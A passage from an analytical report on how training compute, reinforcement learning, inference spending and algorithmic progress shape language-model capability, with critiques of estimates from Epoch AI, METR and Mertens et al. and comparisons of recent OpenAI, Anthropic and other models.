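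In these results, only the upper limit on scores after further training rose consistently with pretraining compute. Before further training, models with more pretraining compute often scored below models with less. Knowing the compute also helped forecast the upper limit less than one might expect, since the curves' error on newer models was only about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the six benchmarks, but only one of them rose clearly with compute.

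Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which are generally smaller than frontier models. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar curve also fitted closed frontier models on a hard subset of GPQA, but only for those with a known compute figure.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A FLOP of reinforcement learning can improve a model much more or much less than a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models let them productively use much more compute after pretraining.

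Epoch AI illustrates the change with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards. With the new methods, the same $2 million of later training could bring a model with $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

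Extra spending on reinforcement learning had a high return because the starting budget was small. Epoch AI estimates that tripling reinforcement learning was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In its example, the extra reinforcement learning would cost $4 million and the extra pretraining $400 million, so each extra dollar improved the model at least a hundred times as much when spent on reinforcement learning.

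Gains this cheap can't last long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending on it would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling the original pretraining. After that, developers would need a much larger total budget for the next large gain, unless somebody finds another cheap method.

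### Trading training compute for inference

Developers can also improve answers by using more compute when the model runs. A reasoning model can work through more steps, or it can attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. One estimate is that running a model with about 25 times the compute gives roughly the same improvement as training it with ten times the compute.

Whether extra training or extra inference is cheaper depends on how much people use the model. Suppose training costs $100 million, and ten times as much training gives the same gain as 25 times as much inference. The extra training would add $900 million. If answering all the users' questions costs $10 million, the extra inference would add only $240 million. If the answers cost $100 million, it would add $2.4 billion, and training more would be cheaper. (The example leaves out the higher running cost of a larger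 model.) Extra inference therefore suits a few very hard problems, such as open questions in mathematics, better than a popular chatbot.

Many developers of popular products deliberately make the opposite trade, training a small model on far more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. According to the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 2.6 times as many tokens. It would need about 30% more training compute but only half as much compute for each token it processes in use. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved would equal the extra compute spent on training.

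A developer's choice of training compute is partly commercial. Two models with equal scores can have quite different training budgets because one developer expected more customers. A model's score can also rise without new training if its developer lets it use more compute on each answer.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's recent releases provide a rough test of these ideas. Each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025, and it disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 came out six months later and was better than GPT-4.5 at coding and many other tasks, even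 though Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute.

Epoch AI's other figures support that conclusion fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. At the 15–35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for most training, the run would have used between 4.6 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 could have used more compute than GPT-4.5 only if GPT-4.5's chip count, running time and utilisation were all near the bottom of their ranges, or if the speculative GPT-5 figure is much too low.

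OpenAI chose a smaller final training run for GPT-5 because reinforcement learning offered better returns, and applying it to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, training tasks and time. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals to release something soon. Epoch AI also points out that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore a poor example of progress on less money.

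In September 2025, Epoch AI correctly predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Our World in Data reports 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about 14 times the figure for GPT-5 and six times the middle value for GPT-4.5. Transformer had calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to stay on the old trend. OpenAI's training runs reached roughly that size one generation late. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the run its largest and said it used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas.

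GPT-6 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models, though how much better depends on the comparison. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, 16 points above GPT-5. Thirteen months of progress at the frontier's recent pace would have added about 15 points. GPT-6 Astra was only four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

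The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found a less favourable result on a second index. In its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new model scored 61 on general intelligence, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Its clearest advantage was efficiency on a set of coding tasks, where it scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with a third of the tokens. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so each task cost about the same. Some of the benefit of a larger training run may therefore be fewer tokens per task instead of higher scores.

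GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller training run, which contradicts the rule that larger runs give better models but is consistent with a rule about effective compute. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI also changed its methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

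### Time horizons and a slowdown in compute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then gives models the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

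From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute grew exponentially too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(efficiency × training compute)

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−q) × (experimental compute)^p

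In the first equation, the horizon is some function F of effective compute. The second describes research on better methods. The exponent p measures how much experiments help, and q measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing the second equation by efficiency gives efficiency's growth rate, which is proportional to (experimental compute)^p / efficiency^q. That rate stays constant only if efficiency grows p/q times as fast as experimental compute.

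If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = g × (1 + p/q) × growth of research compute

A 1% increase in training compute alone lengthens the horizon by g%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate g at about 0.454 and take p/q to be about 0.95. With fixed methods, ten times the training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments would eventually make it 7.7 times as long, because the experiments also produce better methods. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

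The estimate of g comes from two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used similar methods for every model size in its family. After removing differences in starting level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the horizon. This rose to 95% after adjusting for how well each developer had balanced parameters and tokens. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

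The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The delays are relative to a continuation of the old trend.

| Task length | Success rate | Returns to compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Constant | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | Constant | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | Constant | 7 years |
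| One week | 50% | Diminishing | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The last row comes from a version of the model in which each further increase in compute helps a little less, as the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest.

Progress has since been much faster than the seven-month trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the old trend would have given roughly seven hours by November 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, extended the old trend from a later and higher starting point and still got less than 20 hours by the end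 of the year.

The 27-hour horizon is less certain than the faster pace. METR measured it on new and harder tasks, and few people have completed the longest ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An earlier METR update (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

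Growth in compute alone can't easily explain this acceleration. A doubling time of 3.6 months means that time horizons grow about tenfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so under their model research compute would now also have to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and better chips cannot make up the difference. One likely explanation is that the gains from reinforcement learning took little compute.

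AI models now do some of the research that improves AI. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that only compute limits the search for better methods, so more researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

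Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which research depends on staff as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human hiring makes little difference, but AI agents could multiply research labour much faster. If research labour grew tenfold a year, the slowdown under the same formula would be roughly 30%, and the delays would be shorter than those in the table.

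## Do the developers with the most compute have the best models?

Scaling experiments keep the method fixed, but competing developers also differ in methods, data and staff. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used statistics to separate these differences from the effect of compute and concluded that training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure is based on two models, and the compute estimate for one of them is doubtful. Their data better support the weaker conclusion that a developer with a hundred times a rival's compute will nearly always have the better model, but one with twice as much often won't.

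### The data and the equation

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most of the scores come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which tested open-weight models under the same conditions. The researchers added closed models from other sources and calculated training compute with the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. They then fitted this equation:

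ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The y on the left is the share of questions a model answers correctly, corrected for lucky guesses. Dividing y by 1 − y gives the odds, or the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a straight line can fit them even though scores flatten as they approach 100%.

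On the right, β₀ is a constant, C is training compute, and β is the gain from having ten times as much of it. The other three terms are:

- **Period:** a bonus for all models released in the same stretch of 9 to 12 months. It represents better methods that spread through the whole field.
- **Developer:** a bonus for all of one company's models. It represents methods that the company keeps to itself, the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten large developers have a bonus each, and the rest share one with others of similar size.
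- **Model:** whatever difference remains.

Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% gets one answer right for each one wrong. With ten times the compute, it would get 2.2 right for each one wrong, a score of 69%. A model that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which would rise to 8.8 to 1, a score of 90%.

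Dividing a bonus by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Models from the last period have a bonus of 0.69 over those from the first. Since 0.69 / 0.79 is about 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, the shared improvement in methods had about the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute.

### Why compute explains a third of the variation or nearly all of it

Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and 45% across the 122 models from the ten large developers. Depending on the sample, differences between developers explain 14–34% and shared progress explains 3–10%. The remaining 32–47% is specific to individual models.

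The frontier result comes from a comparison of two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the first period, at 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 had the highest in the last, at 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues divided the gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between Meta and OpenAI | +0.3 |
| Difference between the individual models | −1.3 |
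| Total | +2.5 |

By their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That is 3.7 tenfold increases, each adding 0.79, for a total of 2.9. The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is less than one tenfold increase and adds only 0.7. Compute therefore contributed about four times as much as shared progress, and more than the whole gain in performance. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's.

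The figure of 80–90% comes from a related calculation that divides each model's own score into parts. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the starting point from which compute is counted. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but a starting point of 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%. The changes in log-odds in the table don't depend on the starting point.

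The results for the whole sample and for the frontier are compatible, because compute matters more when the models being compared differ more in compute. Many of the 809 models are adapted versions of the same originals, with 770 leaderboard entries derived from just 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues assigned each version its original's training tokens, so compute can explain little of the difference between versions of the same original, though it can explain much of the difference between models whose compute differs 5,000-fold.

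The spread among individual models is more informative about competition between leading developers than either percentage. After controlling for period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 90th would raise a score of 50% to about 78%, while doubling the compute would raise it only to 56%.

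That spread allows a rough estimate of how often the developer with more compute has the better model. The table assumes that the individual differences follow a bell curve and that the two developers are otherwise equally efficient.

| Advantage in compute | Chance of having the better model |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% |
| 3 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

These estimates are probably too low for flagship models. The 41-fold spread includes minor and specialised models, and companies can test several versions before choosing a flagship to release.

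### Microsoft's 60-fold advantage

Mertens and colleagues express each developer's bonus as a multiple of small developers' efficiency. They put Microsoft at 60.5 and DeepSeek at 2.3. Applying their conversion to the other published coefficients gives about 61 for Nvidia, 23 for the Chinese developer 01.AI, 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models, 6 for Google and 5 for Meta. This order is strange because DeepSeek is famous for efficiency and Microsoft's own models have never led the field.

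Microsoft's best-known models from this period are the small models of its Phi family, which it trained partly on text generated by larger models. The regression includes only the small model's compute, so whatever the larger model contributed shows up as Microsoft's efficiency. The same applies to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B model by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original. Minitron's own training took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 300 times as much.

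DeepSeek's low efficiency figure is at least partly due to a counting error. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the usual rule applied to all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth as much. Epoch AI leaves DeepSeek-V3 off its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with the lower estimate. Correcting the entry would make DeepSeek look considerably more efficient.

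The estimates for the leading American developers are too uncertain to rank them. The 95% range for OpenAI's efficiency runs from about one-fifth to about 550 times that of small developers. A developer's relative efficiency also varies with model size. When Mertens and colleagues split the large developers' models at the median compute, Nvidia ranked second of seven developers among the smaller models and last of ten among the larger ones.

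Developers also buy part of their efficiency through experiments, which take up much of their research compute. The regression counts only the compute used to train each model, so any benefit from those experiments appears in the developer or model terms. Money could therefore be the main advantage even if the developer effect is large.

### Does the frontier result hold up?

Neither model in the frontier comparison, Llama 2 70B or GPT-4.5, was the best of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B and scores almost 13 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's o1 came out two months before GPT-4.5 and scores five points higher. Mertens and colleagues left out o1 and nine other reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute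 was still the largest factor.

The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is a bigger problem. Mertens and colleagues took the figures for several closed models from the website LifeArchitect.AI and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. For GPT-4.5 they use 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. The estimate based on its chips and training time has a middle value of 1.5 × 10²⁶ and an upper limit of 4.9 × 10²⁶. Using the middle value cuts compute's contribution from 2.9 to about 1.8, which is 70% of the total gain. Across the full range of that estimate, compute's share is between 54% and 86%.

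Starting from GPT-4 reduces compute's share of the progress further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 used about seven times as much. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress over roughly the same two years was 7.5-fold, so compute and shared methods may have contributed about equally at the frontier.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI figures and found that compute remained the main source of frontier progress. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%. They attribute 1.5 of its gain over Llama 2 70B to compute, but that depends on the inflated parameter count. With 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. That is worth about 0.5 in log-odds, roughly a quarter of the actual gain. (The published table for this version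 has a separate mistake. It gives the total gain as 2.5, but its parts add up to 1.2 and the two scores imply 1.8.)

The results also change with the choice of models:

| Sample | Models | Gain in log-odds from ten times the compute | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Ten large developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Ten large developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
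| Ten large developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51 |

The last row is the most relevant to the frontier. Among the larger models, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to only 61%, and shared progress was worth far more than in the full sample. At that rate, even a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain only about two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Errors in the compute figures for closed models could themselves make compute's effect look weaker, so this correction should not be added to the earlier one. The range from 1.7 to 51 is too wide to show much about how fast shared methods improved.

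As another check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with 785 models' scores on MATH Level 5. Compute accounted for 75% of the frontier score at the start and 73% at the end. Shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute. The spread between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers focused on mathematics.

On both tests, therefore, compute looks like the largest single influence when models differ enormously in scale. Both tests also show large differences in efficiency between individual models. The 80–90% figure is much less certain, as is any ranking of developers by efficiency. Mertens and colleagues argue that no company is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute. That may be right, but their data cannot show it, because they measure the compute behind each model, not the compute available to each company.

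Training compute became a worse predictor of frontier capability as reasoning models became dominant. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Over the same two and a half years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which scores 24 points above GPT-4 on the index, used only about three times GPT-4's training compute. It also estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Frontier progress could therefore have depended heavily on compute even though the best models' final training runs grew slowly.

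### Compute and capability in late 2026

The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of the total compute each of five developers was using at the end of 2025, and the highest score any of its models had on the capability index by August 2026. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

| Developer | Compute in use, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range | Best index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 161.7 |
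| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 156.2 |

The three developers with the most compute also had the three best scores, but in a different order. The rank correlation is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Five developers can be ranked in 120 orders, and 21 of those would match the compute ranking at least this well, so the agreement could easily be chance. The compute figures also include inference, and most of their ranges overlap.

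OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and about one and a half times as much as Anthropic. With gaps that small, the spread that Mertens and colleagues found would often be enough for a developer with less compute to have the better model. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may since have narrowed. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

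Rankings of newer models disagree about which company leads. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI models also top Epoch AI's index. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

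Comparing individual training runs is harder because most of the recent leading models have no public compute estimate. The table lists the eight prominent models from 2025 and 2026 that have both a compute estimate and an index score. The GPT-4.5 compute figure is the middle estimate based on its chips and training time.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
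| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 166 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 142 |

GPT-6 Astra has both the most compute and the highest score, but it is also more than a year newer than the rest. Among the seven models from 2025, there is almost no rank correlation between compute and score (about 0.04). Release dates don't explain the weak correlation, since GPT-5 was the newest of the seven and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the oldest.

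Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score on Artificial Analysis' general index at about 15% of the cost per task. The low cost suggests that Sol is a smaller model, but it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

The compute figures are too rough to rule out a real relationship between compute and model quality. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong in either direction by a factor of three if labelled "confident", ten if "likely" and 31 if "speculative". GPT-5's estimate is speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and it is uncertain whether GPT-5 or Grok 4 used more compute.

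Adding more models from Epoch AI's lists would not necessarily improve the test. Epoch AI inferred the compute of several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores, so those models can't be used in a test like this. The method also hides differences in efficiency. When Epoch AI tried it on DeepSeek-V2, whose training compute was already known, the estimate was 4.6 times too high because the method attributed the effect of the model's efficiency to extra compute.

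Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure. There appear to be no public compute estimates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

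## How fast does a given level of capability get cheaper?

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because their methods and data improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The faster it falls, the less a small budget delays a developer in reaching the leader's current level. If it falls slowly, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could be two years behind.

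The disagreement is partly because "algorithmic progress" can mean two different rates. The *catch-up rate* is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. At a catch-up rate of 10 times a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. The *frontier rate* is how fast better methods would raise the capability of the best models if their training compute stayed the same.

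On a graph of capability against training compute, a better method moves the curve. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the compute saved at a given capability, and the vertical distance is the capability gained from a given amount of compute.

Developers that are catching up also have advantages the leaders lacked. They know the level is reachable, can often read how another developer did it, and can train on the outputs of a model that has already reached it. The catch-up rate therefore reflects these advantages as well as better methods, and a high rate doesn't mean the frontier is advancing quickly.

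The catch-up rate is easier to measure than the frontier rate, since it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. The frontier rate depends on what older methods would have achieved with today's budgets. Nobody has trained a 2012 design on a 2026 cluster, so researchers extrapolate from much smaller models.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The usual baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, recount. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a rate of 2.8 times a year, and the total saving was about 22,000-fold. (Eleven full years at that rate would give about 93,000-fold, so the total corresponds to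 between nine and ten years.)

The 2024 study covers only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for the correlation between compute and better methods might cut the estimated saving about tenfold.

Two other figures are close to the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3× a year based on the falling price of running models. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a study of old pretraining runs, an executive's guess and a calculation from prices measure different things.

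In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues estimated both rates from more recent data. They used the capability scores of finished models, so their figures include gains from training after pretraining. Their equation is:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168.

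The value of b, calculated for each frontier model, rose by 0.297 units a year. This frontier rate is about half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Overall, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress and extra compute for the rest. Dividing the frontier rate by k (0.168) and exponentiating gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell about sixfold a year.

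The full range is from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because k is so uncertain. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a central estimate of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. If k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress, and matching each unit of that progress with compute alone would take more compute. Both effects raise the estimate. Ho and colleagues could not explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1. In an appendix, they compared models of similar capability directly and got a median of about 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400, but they considered that method less reliable.

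The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from Artificial Analysis and compute estimates from Epoch AI. The essay sets a threshold every five points on the scale. For each threshold, it lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median across thresholds was 16 times a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds with better data was 57 times a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

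Leaving out the 45-point threshold would cut that weighted average from 57 to about 25. At this threshold, the compute needed appeared to fall by a factor of about 30,000 a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with less than a tenth of the compute. The difference arose because Anthropic used much less compute than xAI to reach a similar level, not because training became ten times as efficient in a week.

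A critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had produced the high result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author repeated the analysis without both models, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim. Removing single models did greatly change the results at some thresholds. At 40 points, the estimate ranged from about 9 to 17,000 times a year, depending on which model the author left out.

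The method also tends to exaggerate the catch-up rate. It selects the model with the lowest compute at each level, so any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave 200 times a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which substitute inference compute for training compute, and their developers may have tuned them for the benchmarks. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

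Two Alibaba models give some support to a high rate, though two models from one developer are weak evidence about the whole field. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, although Alibaba trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given level of capability would fall about 40-fold a year. The two models were close in ability even before further training.

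The evidence fits a catch-up rate of 10 to 25 times a year better than a rate of 3 or 60. The baseline of about 3 leaves out all improvements made after pretraining, which include some of the cheapest recent gains, and the estimate of 60 depends heavily on one threshold. The critic and the author ended up fairly close. For one level of capability, the critic forecast that the cost would fall 13-fold over the year to September 2026, and the author forecast 20-fold.

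### Methods that save more at larger scale

These estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails for the two most important improvements from 2012 to 2023.

They started with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure the effect. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its newer components one at a time with older versions. These components included the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the way the model represents word order. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than half.

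The improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, would raise the total to about 76-fold, which is nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold saving in the 2024 study.

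The next experiments explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. Suppose an LSTM needs four times as much compute for each further improvement and a Transformer needs only three times as much. If they start level, the Transformer's saving is about fourfold after five improvements and 18-fold after ten. In general, if the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, then:

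compute saved ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving was almost the same at every scale when they compared a modern Transformer with a version with the older components. For the move from LSTMs to Transformers, b is larger than a, so the saving grows with the budget.

Switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training text also saves more compute at larger scale. An earlier scaling law, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, recommended using more of the compute budget for parameters and less for text. The two recommendations are similar for small models but diverge as budgets grow.

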